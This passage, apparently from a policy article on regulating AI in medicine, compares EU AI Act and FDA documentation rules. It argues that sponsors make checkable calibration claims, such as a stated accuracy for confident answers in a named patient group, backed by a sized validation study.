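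The EU AI Act already requires providers of general-purpose models to give documentation to the companies that build on them, whereas the FDA's master file is voluntary. The required documentation does not include calibration results, so a device maker still has to measure calibration itself. The Act does not cover AI that companies develop and use solely for scientific research, so much of drug discovery is exempt in Europe, as it is under the FDA's draft.

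### What a numerical standard would have to specify

Regulators have good reasons not to write "calibration error below 0.05" into a rule. As the earlier examples showed, the measured error depends on how the tester groups the scores and on chance, and a good average can hide overconfidence about one group of patients. Whether a given calibration error does harm also depends on the treatment threshold.

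A regulator could instead require each sponsor to make a claim that others can check, such as that answers given with at least 95% confidence are right at least 93% of the time in a named group of patients. If the true accuracy of those answers is 95%, the sponsor would need about 900 of them to have an 80% chance of showing this at the 95% confidence level. That is a large study, but not an unreasonable one for a device that adjusts insulin. A sponsor that could not afford it could make a weaker claim, and clinicians would see a lower guaranteed accuracy next to the score.

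Such a claim would fit the existing texts without a new law. The FDA's drug draft and M15 tie the evidence to a context of use, the AI Act requires thresholds set in advance, and Annex 22 would require manufacturers to record the scores. None of them yet requires a company to publish how often its model's confident answers are wrong.
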